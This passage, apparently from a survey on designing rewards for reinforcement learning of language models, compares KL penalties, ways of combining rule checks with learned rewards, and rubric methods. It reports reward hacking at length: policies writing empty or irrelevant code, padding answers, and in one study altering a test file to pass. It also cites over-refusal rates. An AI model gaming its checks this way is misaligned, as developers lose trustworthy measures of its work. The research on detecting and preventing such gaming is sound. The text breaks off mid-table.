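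Later comparisons of forward and reverse KL disagree. They mostly use mathematics problems with answer keys, so they measure lost variety rather than exploitation of rules. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with reverse KL, or with no penalty, reduced the chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct. Forward KL improved both this measure and the success rate of single attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a distribution-matching term to ordinary training prevented collapse. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL on a small model, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than mathematics requires. Generating melodies or essays requires more variety than solving mathematics problems, so forward KL may suit those tasks better, but none of these comparisons tested them.

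Leaving out the penalty can look harmless if the test resembles the training material. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), models trained without it for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems scored higher on similar problems, but their scores collapsed on much harder ones. A modified penalty, called conditional KL, gave better accuracy than the usual one when both restrained the model to a similar degree.

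The penalty may also do little more than limit how far training goes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same distance from the reference model, training with a KL penalty achieves a higher reward than stopping early without one, but no more of the quality the reward is meant to measure. If so, stopping training once the divergence reaches a set limit might work as well as the penalty.

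### The reference model's habits

Even a perfectly trained policy keeps the reference model's faults that the rules don't cover. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so if a third of the reference model's lint-free programs give wrong answers, a third of the perfectly trained policy's will too.

A fault can also return in a form that the rules permit. The G version of the melody generator still produced runs of repeated notes, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the original network's strong tendency to repeat notes. Hardly any of these runs were long enough to incur the heavy penalty. But one of the rules discouraged correlation between a melody and the same melody shifted by one beat, and this correlation was still 0.55 for G, compared with −0.10 for Ψ.

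Strengthening the penalty would make this problem worse, because it would tie the policy more closely to the current reference model's tendencies, but using a better reference model would reduce it.

### Scores without a ceiling

A penalty of fixed strength *c* may not prevent collapse when the reward has no upper limit. Suppose a rule reward gives 0.98 points for each additional sentence, and the reference model adds another sentence of filler 5% of the time. Each extra sentence then multiplies a text's weight by 0.05 × exp(0.98/*c*). At *c* = 1 this factor is about 0.13, so longer texts remain rarer than shorter ones. At *c* = 0.25 it is about 2.5, so texts become more probable with each added sentence, up to whatever length the system allows. The factor equals 1 at *c* ≈ 0.33, and below that value longer texts are favored.

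In this case, a strong enough penalty works. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may not work when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of the reward exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. For any such reward, any target gain in average reward and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

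The proof uses a policy that produces extreme scores slightly more often than the reference model but otherwise behaves like it. Suppose an ordinary output has a 1/*t*² chance of scoring above *t*. A policy that raises this chance to 10/*t* gains about 20 points on average. With *t* = 1,000, it writes an extreme output 1% of the time, and its divergence from the reference model is about 0.08. With *t* = 1,000,000, it writes one only once in 100,000 outputs and gains the same 20 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, nearly all the policy's outputs are no better than before, and the penalty for the change is very small.

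The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more often move far from the reference model. More encouragingly, they also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit.

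Rule rewards often violate the independence assumption. An empty program, for example, is useless because it has no code, and it earns undeserved points for the same reason.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two learned reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models overrated. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of more than 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

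Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Pass-or-fail checks and rubric scores between 0 and 1 already have such limits. A cap can cause problems when extreme values matter, such as huge losses in stock trading, but for most rule scores it removes little of value. Even with a cap, a degenerate output can still score higher than good work, as the three-output example shows.

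### Likely outputs that say nothing

A likelihood term relies on worthless outputs being improbable, but an uninformative output can be quite likely under the reference model. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trained small Llama models, without an answer key, to produce outputs in a fixed format. One task was to translate English sentences into glosses, which are written labels for the signs of a sign language. The main reward was the average log-probability per token that the frozen original model assigned to the translation.

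In one example, a search for probable translations produced one that replaced three content words with a generic "X" and left out others. The frozen model gave it a score of −1.02, almost the same as the −0.98 it gave the correct translation. The flawed translation scored only 11 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct translation from 0 to 100.

Tuccio and colleagues distinguished such outputs by adding a reverse reward. They gave the frozen model the translation and measured the probability it assigned to the original English sentence. A row of X's contains little information about the original, and it scored −2.97, by far the lowest of the four translations they compared.

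The same problem occurred when the models had to list the people, organisations and places named in a sentence. An empty field always fits the format. The table shows how often the smallest model left a field empty that should have contained a name, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly listed names.

| Training | Needed fields left empty | F1 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 43.5 |
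| Likelihood reward only | 23.7% | 59.7 |
| Three-quarters likelihood, one-quarter reverse | 7.9% | 62.5 |
| Reverse reward only | 2.1% | 54.8 |

The likelihood reward improved the lists overall but nearly tripled the number of missing entries. Training also included a small KL penalty toward the same frozen model, but this could do little to discourage outputs that already had high probability under that model.

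The reverse reward caused other faults when used alone. The model probably filled fields that should have stayed empty, or filled them with the wrong names. In the translation task, one meaningless fragment, THERE-DESC, appeared 140 times in 2,000 translations, compared with 33 under the likelihood reward alone. A model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards beat the untrained model in all nine combinations of task and model size, by 9.8 points on average, when neither used search to generate its outputs.

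A reverse reward suits tasks where the output should preserve the input's content, such as translation, extraction and some kinds of summary. It would help less with a melody, because a request for a tune in C major leaves most of the tune unspecified. A model free to write anything could also get a high reverse reward by copying its input, but the required formats largely prevented this here.

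## How should rules be combined with learned or outcome-based rewards?

A likelihood term keeps a policy's output close to ordinary writing but doesn't measure whether the writing is useful. Designers often add a second score that does, such as the share of unit tests passed or the prediction of a learned preference model. How they combine the two scores determines whether an empty output can still get the highest score.

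Suppose an empty output scores 1.0 on the rules and 0 on usefulness, while a good output scores 0.8 and 0.9. A policy early in training may seldom produce good outputs, so suppose also that a weak attempt scores 0.4 and 0.3. Four formulas are common:

- **Weighted sum.** The reward is *w* × rules + (1 − *w*) × usefulness, where *w* is the weight on the rules.
- **Product.** The reward is rules × usefulness.
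- **Gate.** The reward is the rule score if usefulness is at least 0.5, and zero otherwise.
- **Ordered rewards.** The reward is usefulness alone until that reaches 0.5. From there on, the rule score is added to it.

| Output | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Sum, *w* = 0.9 | Product | Gate | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak attempt | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |
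| Good | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The sum is higher for the empty output than for the good one when *w* > 0.9 − 0.1*w*, or *w* > 9/11 (about 0.82). Few designers would give the rules that much weight, but the sum is higher for the empty output than for the weak attempt once *w* exceeds one-third. With equal weights, a policy that can only produce weak attempts gets more reward by outputting nothing, as it could under the sum in Yao and colleagues' REAL.

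The product ranks all three outputs correctly, but it is zero whenever either score is zero. If the rule score is all or nothing, a useful program with one lint warning scores no higher than an empty file. The gate gives the weak attempt and the empty output the same zero, so a policy that produces only those two learns nothing from comparing them. The ordered reward avoids both problems here, but someone has to choose the threshold.

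### Fitting the weights of a sum

In their work on refusals at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues used a sum and let an algorithm choose the weights:

total = learned helpfulness score + sum of (weight × rule feature)

Most of the rule features were probabilities the checker assigned to yes-or-no statements. The helpfulness model was trained on comparisons that included no dangerous requests, and its scores did not separate good refusals from bad ones or from dangerous answers.

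For about 6,700 prompts, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known quality. When a request called for a refusal, these could be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as moralising, and an answer with the forbidden content. The algorithm looked for weights that would make the total for the better answer in each pair exceed the total for the worse one by at least 1. Its loss for each pair was

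max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better answer)

If the helpfulness model gives the forbidden answer 3 points and the ideal refusal 1, the rules must score the refusal at least 3 points higher than the forbidden answer to bring this loss to zero. The fitted weights therefore compensate for the errors of this particular helpfulness model.

Members of the research team then judged answers from three large models without knowing which model had written which.

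| Reward used in training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and added few needless refusals. The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. All three models scored similarly on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

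On a medium-sized model, fitted weights led to more unsafe answers but fewer refusals of harmless requests than one set of weights chosen by hand. With the fitted weights, 5.5% of answers were unsafe and 6.3% of harmless requests were refused. With the hand-chosen weights, which were large and evenly spaced, the figures were 1.4% and 12.3%.

A refusal is the safety equivalent of an empty program, but the policy didn't learn to refuse everything, probably because the rules penalised refusing harmless requests and rewarded complete answers. When Mu and colleagues used the rules alone on safety-related prompts, without the helpfulness score, needless refusals rose only slightly. The rules also corrected the over-cautious reward model trained on human safety labels. With them added, the medium-sized policy answered 92% of harmless requests, up from 75%.

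OpenAI later moved away from a plain sum. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward built from a safety score and a helpfulness score. Truly unsafe content gets zero reward however helpful it is, and safe but unhelpful content gets little. A refusal can still get a good reward if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

### Multiplying the scores

An earlier text-simplification system shows how multiplying scores can block several shortcuts at once. *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs without showing it human simplifications. The reward multiplied scores for simplicity, fluency and retained content, each between 0 and 1, because a product falls sharply when any one of its factors does. Two guardrails could also set the whole reward to zero.

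| Part of the reward | What it checks | Fault it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Whether the reading grade falls, and words become more common, by about a target amount | Text as hard as the original, or harder |
| Fluency | Whether the text is probable under a language model and resembles real paragraphs | Broken phrases with extra full stops |
| Retained content | Whether a model that reads the new text can fill in words blanked out of the original | Missing facts |
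| Length guardrail | Whether the text is 0.6 to 1.5 times as long as the original | Drastic cuts and padding |
| Name guardrail | Whether every name in the text also appears in the original | Invented people and places |

The researchers tested the three main scores by leaving out one at a time. Without the fluency score, the model wrote "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone", adding full stops like those that lower the reading grade of the nurses' sentence about liver cancer. Without the score for retained content, it no longer mentioned that the rover was on Mars. Without the simplicity score, its text was harder to read than the original. The researchers did not test the guardrails this way.

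A policy can learn to exploit a fixed language model, for example by changing capital letters, so Laban and colleagues added a discriminator to the fluency reward. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell real paragraphs from the policy's. They kept retraining it so that it could learn to recognise new tricks as the policy adopted them.

The trained model lowered the Flesch–Kincaid grade of every test paragraph. It improved only 72% of them on Lexile, a readability measure that was not part of the reward, while rewrites by professional educators improved 79%. Some of the model's apparent success was therefore specific to the formula in the reward.

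Laban and colleagues also tested whether the texts helped people. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a short news article and answered five multiple-choice questions, resubmitting until every answer was right. They took an average of 174.0 seconds with the original, 163.3 with the educators' versions, and 142.6 with the model's version, 18% less than with the original.

The model's texts were also 13% shorter than the originals, while the educators' were 8% longer. After an adjustment for length, readers were 6% faster than expected with the model's texts and 15% faster with the educators'. The product yielded useful simplifications, but their brevity may account for much of the gain in reading speed.

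*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared multiplying two rewards with adding them. Its method, VARL, multiplies an outcome check by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that an output came from a set of demonstrations, usually written by people. In one task, a model had to fix bugs in Python programs, and the outcome check was a set of unit tests. Training on the tests alone led the model to rewrite programs from scratch, although the prompt told it not to. With the discriminator, the model's edits were about as small as those of human programmers, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 50% to 65%. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference.

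The second task was easier to cheat on. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the file containing the test, so it could pass by altering the test. Here, the product clearly worked better than the sum. When the discriminator detected an altered test, its low score cancelled the point for passing under the product, but the sum still awarded that point in full.

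### Counting rules only after quality

Some designers make rules secondary to a general judgement of quality. In *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a learned preference model scores each output, and a more specific reward counts only if that score is above a threshold. In both experiments, about 30% of the starting model's outputs exceeded the threshold. The specific reward is always positive, so an output above the threshold earns more than any output below it.

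One experiment involved translating European Parliament speeches from Spanish into English. The researchers considered four specific rewards: LanguageTool's count of grammar errors, a readability score, the length of the translation, and a program's confidence that the text was in English. To choose one, they generated two translations of each passage, one by always taking the most probable next token and one by sampling at random. They then counted how often each reward ranked the two translations differently from the preference model. They chose LanguageTool's error count because its rankings differed least often.

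This test removes rules that conflict with the general reward on ordinary outputs. But it can also remove the most informative rules, since a rule that always agrees with the preference model can't correct that model's mistakes. The test also provides little evidence about degenerate outputs, because the starting model rarely produces them.

The ordering brought small gains. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ordered version won 52.0% of the comparisons that had a clear winner against a weighted sum, and 51.0% against the preference model alone. Results varied by two or three percentage points between training runs, so neither lead is reliable. The ordered version had fewer grammar errors than the weighted sum in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but its average error rate was slightly higher.

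The choice of LanguageTool didn't matter much either. When Lai and colleagues tried each specific reward in the ordered scheme, the grammar version won 50.6% of its comparisons with the others, as judged by GPT-3.5, and the readability version won almost the same share.

In a second experiment, on answering questions at length, the ordering won 54.0% of comparisons with a weighted sum, but the results varied by almost six points between runs. Training on the specific reward alone, here a learned score for factual accuracy, did about as well as the ordering. These experiments show that ordered rewards can work, but not that they are much better than a sum with sensible weights.

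### Keeping one rule

Rules can also play a much smaller part. In *RL-Duet*, Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a system to accompany a human melody in real time, and replaced nearly all the musical rules with learned models. They argued that nobody can write a complete list of rules and that existing rules conflict, since some favor changes of pitch while others favor repetition.

Their reward averaged the scores of six networks trained on Bach's chorales. Some scored how well a note followed from both parts so far, one used only the machine's part, and another scored only how well the machine's notes fitted the human part. The researchers used several networks because a single one may give high scores to dull or unpleasant passages, and different networks are less likely to make the same mistake.

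They kept one rule from Jaques and colleagues' melody generator, a penalty of 1 point for repeating a note too often. A network trained only to predict Bach's notes tended to repeat the same pitch when it generated music. The networks in the reward had learned by the same kind of prediction and could easily have shared this fault, so the penalty was worth keeping.

In a listening test with 125 people, 58.4% of 2,000 votes favoured the new system over the prediction network. Jiang and colleagues had also trained a version with many of the older musical rules, but left it out of the test because some of its music was obviously bad, with awkward leaps and repetitions that didn't fit the rhythm. This is weak evidence against rules, because they used only some of the original rules, kept weights tuned for a different system, and included no rule about how the two parts should fit together.

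The same approach can protect an outcome reward. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) starts with a reward for correct answers to medical questions and adds penalties for two known shortcuts: revealing the answer directly and ignoring the required structure. Such rules are easy to write because the shortcuts are already known, but they don't protect against shortcuts that nobody has seen yet.

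### Learned scores inside a gate

An outcome check can separate passing answers from failing ones, while a learned model ranks the answers within each group. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, used this design, which they call HERO, for mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with an answer key. HERO rescales the learned scores so that failing answers receive between −α and α, and passing answers receive between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α and β are both 0.05, the best failing answer gets 0.05 and the worst passing answer gets 0.95, regardless of their original learned scores.

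The policy can learn even from a question on which every answer fails the check, because HERO still gives the more promising answers higher rewards. A four-billion-parameter model trained with HERO on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers averaged 62.0% on four standard tests, compared with 58.3% when trained with the check alone and 56.4% with the learned reward alone. On two tests whose answers are harder to check, it averaged 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the check alone and 54.6% with the learned reward alone. Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two signals made training unstable.

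However, the small range doesn't fully limit the learned reward's influence. DeepSeek's formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if every answer fails, differences of a few hundredths become as large as differences between passing and failing. On the hardest questions, a policy trained with that formula would follow only the learned reward.

### Learned security scores and empty code

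For security, a learned model can replace the rule checker. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, wanted to avoid conventional scanners, which are slow, cover a limited set of flaws and often need code that compiles. Their method, SecCoderX, uses the output of an eight-billion-parameter model as a reward. They trained this model to detect whether a program contains a particular kind of flaw.

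The new detector had the same weakness as a linter, since empty code contains no flaws. Unit tests for 24,000 varied tasks would have been too expensive, so the researchers compared each program with the one that the model had written for the same task before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 for properly marked code. Security is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. Length is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. Similarity measures how closely the programs' syntax trees match, from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to four programs, with illustrative values for similarity.

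| Program | Security | Length | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program with a flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Original with the flaw repaired | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Empty code block | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Harmless program of the same length that ignores the task | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The multiplied term turns the empty program's security points into a penalty. But the irrelevant program earns three times as much as the flawed original, because no part of the reward tests whether the code works. A policy that couldn't repair the flaw could learn to write irrelevant programs instead.

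Wu and colleagues don't report such programs, and their results suggest that the models mostly kept doing the task. For the largest of their three models, the share of programs judged safe rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functionality score fell from 57.3 to 56.3. A combined measure, which weights safe code by how well it works, rose from 32.5 to 35.8. Two earlier methods for training models to write secure code reduced this measure to about 20.

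Removing individual terms gave less clear results. Without the similarity term, functionality fell by 5.6 points, but the combined measure rose slightly because more of the programs were safe. Without the length term, safety fell by 5.7 points and functionality rose slightly. The researchers had introduced the length term partly to prevent empty programs, but the version without it did not collapse into producing them.

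### Do the two signals fail on different outputs?

All these methods are open to the objection that a policy can exploit a learned reward too. In *VeriGate* (2026), a policy trained on a learned score for its reasoning steps quickly raised that score, but its final answers hardly became more accurate. The flat accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the policy exploited the score, because the problems were especially hard and even the paper's recommended method made little progress on them. However, the policy's published answers do show it writing in patterns that the learned model scored highly.

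Damani and colleagues found a clearer case in story writing. When they used a language model's preferences as the reward, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods.

The damage from a mistaken learned score depends on the formula. Suppose the learned model wrongly gives the empty output from the first example a usefulness score of 0.6. The gate gives that output 1.0 and the good output 0.8, because usefulness stops mattering once an output has passed the gate. The equal sum, the product and the ordered reward still rank the good output higher, but they too rank the empty output higher once its mistaken score rises above about 0.7.

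Defenders of hybrid rewards reply that the signals fail on different outputs, so one will usually reject a bad output that the other accepts. Tao and colleagues' comparison of checkers supports this for mathematics. They collected 750 answers that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. A learned reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. The two signals made opposite kinds of error, so each could correct the other's.

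But that comparison used ordinary answers, and the mathematical checker had an answer key. A linter accepts an empty file, so combining the linter with a learned reward gives no protection if the learned reward also accepts the file. Even if the rules and the learned model each pass only 10% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, 1% of bad outputs will pass both, and training can then make those outputs more common.

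The number task in Damani and colleagues' study is a better test, because the policy could search for outputs that exploited both signals. Training on the outcome check alone led the policy to alter the test file. Training on the discriminator alone produced few altered tests but hardly improved the arithmetic. Training on the product of the two raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers. Training on the outcome check with a KL penalty instead of the discriminator left the cheating rate above 96% at every penalty strength they tried.

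The discriminator also kept learning, so it could respond to cheating in a way that a fixed reward model could not. Cheating began to spread around step 30 of training, then fell almost to zero. The researchers think that once altered tests became common in the policy's output, the discriminator learned to treat them as a sign of machine-written work.

This protection depends on good demonstrations and on the discriminator's input. The method worked in the number task even though about 10% of the demonstrations contained altered tests, but if cheating had been common in them, the discriminator would have learned little penalty for it. In the story experiment, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter in response. Training was steadier when the discriminator received only summaries of plot, style and tone.

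## Can the rules be extended or rewritten until they suffice?

Each degenerate output reveals a missing rule. An empty program shows that the reward should test whether the code does anything, and a one-word answer shows that it should test content. Optimists expect that designers can eliminate every exploit by repeatedly adding the missing rule and retraining. Jaques and colleagues penalised molecules such as "N" and "CCCCC..." after their network produced them. Those extremes disappeared, but the network's outputs still shifted toward them.

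Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, support the hopeful view with a proof. Suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and that a rubric contains only some of them. Let *g* be the direction in which one update would move the policy's parameters if the reward were true quality, and *h* the direction under the rubric. Then

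‖*g* − *h*‖ ≤ *S* × *W*

where *W* is the total weight of the missing criteria and *S* measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Every missing criterion that the designer finds lowers *W*, and with it the largest possible error.

But the largest possible error can fall while the actual error grows. In the earlier example, a program's quality depends on correctness (worth 5), structure (1) and tidy names (0.5). Adding tidy names to a reward for correctness lowers *W* from 1.5 to 1 but makes the ranking worse. The proof also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that quality is a sum of separate criteria.

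### 350 rules for a chorale

Ebcioğlu's CHORAL shows how far rule-writing can go. This expert system, a program that applies knowledge written as rules, harmonized chorale melodies in the style of Bach by adding alto, tenor and bass parts. Ebcioğlu (1990), in *An Expert System for Harmonizing Chorales in the Style of J.S. Bach*, recalls starting with just over a hundred logical statements about music. A later version had more than 270 rules, and the version described in the 1990 paper had about 350.

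The program worked through the melody in small steps. At each step, it used one set of rules to generate every possible continuation and a second set, the constraints, to reject those that broke an absolute rule. If none remained, the program went back and changed an earlier choice.

Constraints alone were not enough. Ebcioğlu writes that the list of all permitted solutions is impractically long and "quite boring". He therefore added heuristics, which are rules about what is desirable rather than compulsory. The program tried the continuation with the best heuristic score first.

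The heuristics' weights were powers of two. With four heuristics, the weights would be 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the most important one outweighs the other three combined. In a rubric with an ordinary weighted sum, several less important criteria can together outweigh the most important one.

Ebcioğlu reports encouraging results, but CHORAL faced a much easier test than a rule reward does. The user supplied the melody and the program had to fill in the other parts at every step, so it could not earn a perfect score by writing nothing. It also never trained on its own scores. Even so, it needed rules to rank the permitted solutions as well as rules to decide which were permitted. *HARMONET*, a 1991 system, used neural networks trained on Bach's harmonisations instead of hand-written rules.

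### What experts can't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, but can't say how. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied a similar argument to expert systems. They held that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation based on its resemblance to others they have known. When an engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert falls back on the ones beginners learn, so a program built from them may become competent but not expert.

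If they are right, no list of rules can reduce *W* to zero. Dubiel's criticism of the Bach2Bach piece fits this argument, because he heard faults that none of its textbook rules describe.

Defenders of rules can reply that a reward only has to rank good work above whatever else a particular optimiser can produce, which it can do without defining good work. CHORAL needed no rule against silence because it could not produce silence. Liu and Tang's minimum of eight notes stopped their policy from earning points with fragments, even though it doesn't define a tune.

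This reply makes the task finite, but only for one policy and one length of training. A larger model or a longer run can reach outputs the designer never had to consider. Closing one exploit also pushes training toward the next-best one, which is why Zhang and colleagues had to stop training and revise their PowerShell reward several times.

The argument from tacit knowledge also allows for another way of finding rules. An expert who can't list the marks of good work in advance may still see what is wrong with a particular answer, especially when comparing it with a better one.

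### Finding the missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues automated this kind of comparison, using a language model in place of the expert. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics problems, all with rubrics written by people. Before each update, their method pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. o3-mini then looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After eight such comparisons, with duplicates removed, each prompt has about eight new criteria, which count toward the reward alongside the original ones.

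The rubric for a prompt about how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same 9 points as one without it. Comparing the two answers can reveal the padding, and a new criterion can then penalise it. One criterion the method produced is that the answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

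The researchers also tried adding the general requirements that Viswanathan and colleagues had attached to every checklist. In the table, the model trained on science problems produced the results for GPQA (difficult science questions with an answer key), and the model trained on everyday prompts produced the rest.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA | Human rubrics for new prompts |
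|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 55.4 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 61.0 |
| Fixed rubrics plus general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 | 59.4 |
| Fixed rubrics plus new criteria | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 63.2 |

The first four measures don't use the training rubrics, so the policy improved on more than its own checklist. But most of the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval disappears after the adjustment for length. On the adjusted measure, the general requirements did as well as thousands of new criteria. The gain on GPQA amounts to about four questions.

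The method addresses only missing conditions that a language model notices. Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the policy change together, the two can reinforce each other's errors and the criteria can drift. Rezaei and colleagues limit this risk by keeping all the human criteria and only adding to them.

A learned preference model can also stand in for criteria that nobody wrote down. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria in a set of chat rubrics into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. Many prompts had no criteria for some of these, so the researchers took a preference model's score for each answer, subtracted the part that the rubric's dimensions predicted, and used the remainder as an extra dimension.

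On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers without the training rubric, the average scores from late in training were 67.4 with the ordinary rubric reward, 77.1 with the preference model alone, 78.1 with the sum of the two and 79.6 with the new method. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the preference model. The test may also favour that model, because both judge which answer people would prefer.

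### Criteria that make up for one another

Some failures come from how the reward combines its criteria rather than from missing or mistaken criteria. Medical rubrics, for example, often give enough points for easy advice to make up for a missed emergency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy in which a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

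Suppose four criteria, each with a weight of 1, form a group, and the policy learns to meet one of them every time instead of half the time. Under a weighted sum, this adds 0.5 to the expected reward. In the group, it adds 4 × 0.5 × the probability that the other three hold. If each of those holds half the time, independently, the gain is 0.25, but if each holds 90% of the time, it is about 1.46. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for meeting an easy criterion in isolation and increases the reward for completing a nearly finished stage.

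The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on the physicians' criteria, which training did not use, and on the detailed criteria, which resemble those in the reward.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
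| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered more than a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, but the trained model still did much worse on them than the untrained one. Asking the checker for one overall score worked as well as the rewritten groups. But in science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while the overall score and word-for-word grouping each recovered at most 3.2.

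The remaining loss occurs because the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises the score. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. A language model, rather than physicians, applied the physicians' criteria. When two models compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether the new method had improved on the untrained model.

A model trained to imitate sample answers from the same data collection scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than the untrained model and any model trained with these rewards. But its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while the model trained with the rewritten groups scored 65.1.

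Xia and colleagues found a similar trade-off within chat rubrics. As the total score rose, the score for communication style stopped improving, and the score on its conciseness criteria fell steadily. The total could still rise because other dimensions carried more weight.

One proposed remedy compares a group of answers on each dimension separately, normalising the scores with DeepSeek's formula before averaging them across dimensions. Suppose a rubric has nine equally weighted criteria on content and one on brevity. A padded answer meets all nine content criteria but fails on brevity, while a concise answer meets seven and passes on brevity.

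| Way of combining the criteria | Padded answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Plain average of the two dimensions | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Average after DeepSeek's formula | 0 | 0 |

With a plain average, the single brevity criterion determines the result because its score jumps between 0 and 1. The normalised formula gives each answer +1 in one dimension and −1 in the other, so the two answers tie. In the experiments, the plain average lowered the late-training Arena-Hard score from 67.4 to 64.8, while the normalised version raised it to 72.5.

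The normalised version also raised accuracy on GPQA's hardest subset from 40.7% to 49.7%. Neither test uses the training rubric. The gain on HealthBench was small, from 53.8 to 55.7, perhaps because the medical rubrics were already weighted more evenly. The method corrects an imbalance among the existing criteria, but it can't repair a bad criterion. It can even give a bad criterion more influence, because a dimension with one unreliable criterion counts as much as a dimension with ten sound ones.

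### Keeping the target moving

A policy has thousands of updates to learn the weaknesses of a fixed rubric and a fixed checker. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by hiding a random share of the criteria at each step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Hiding criteria at random leaves the same answers ahead on average, but it makes a lead from one criterion less reliable than an equal lead spread across many. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points across ten criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of staying, both leads average 5 points, but the first is always 0 or 10, while the second falls between 3 and 7 about 89% of the time. A trick aimed at one criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier signal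 than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method but don't claim to have proven that it explains their results.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and regularly tested them on new questions with other rubrics, using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the tests. When the largest model was trained with the full medical rubric, its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The rubric and checker had been good enough for the first few hundred steps, which illustrates that a reward's adequacy depends on how far the policy has trained.

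| Largest model | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
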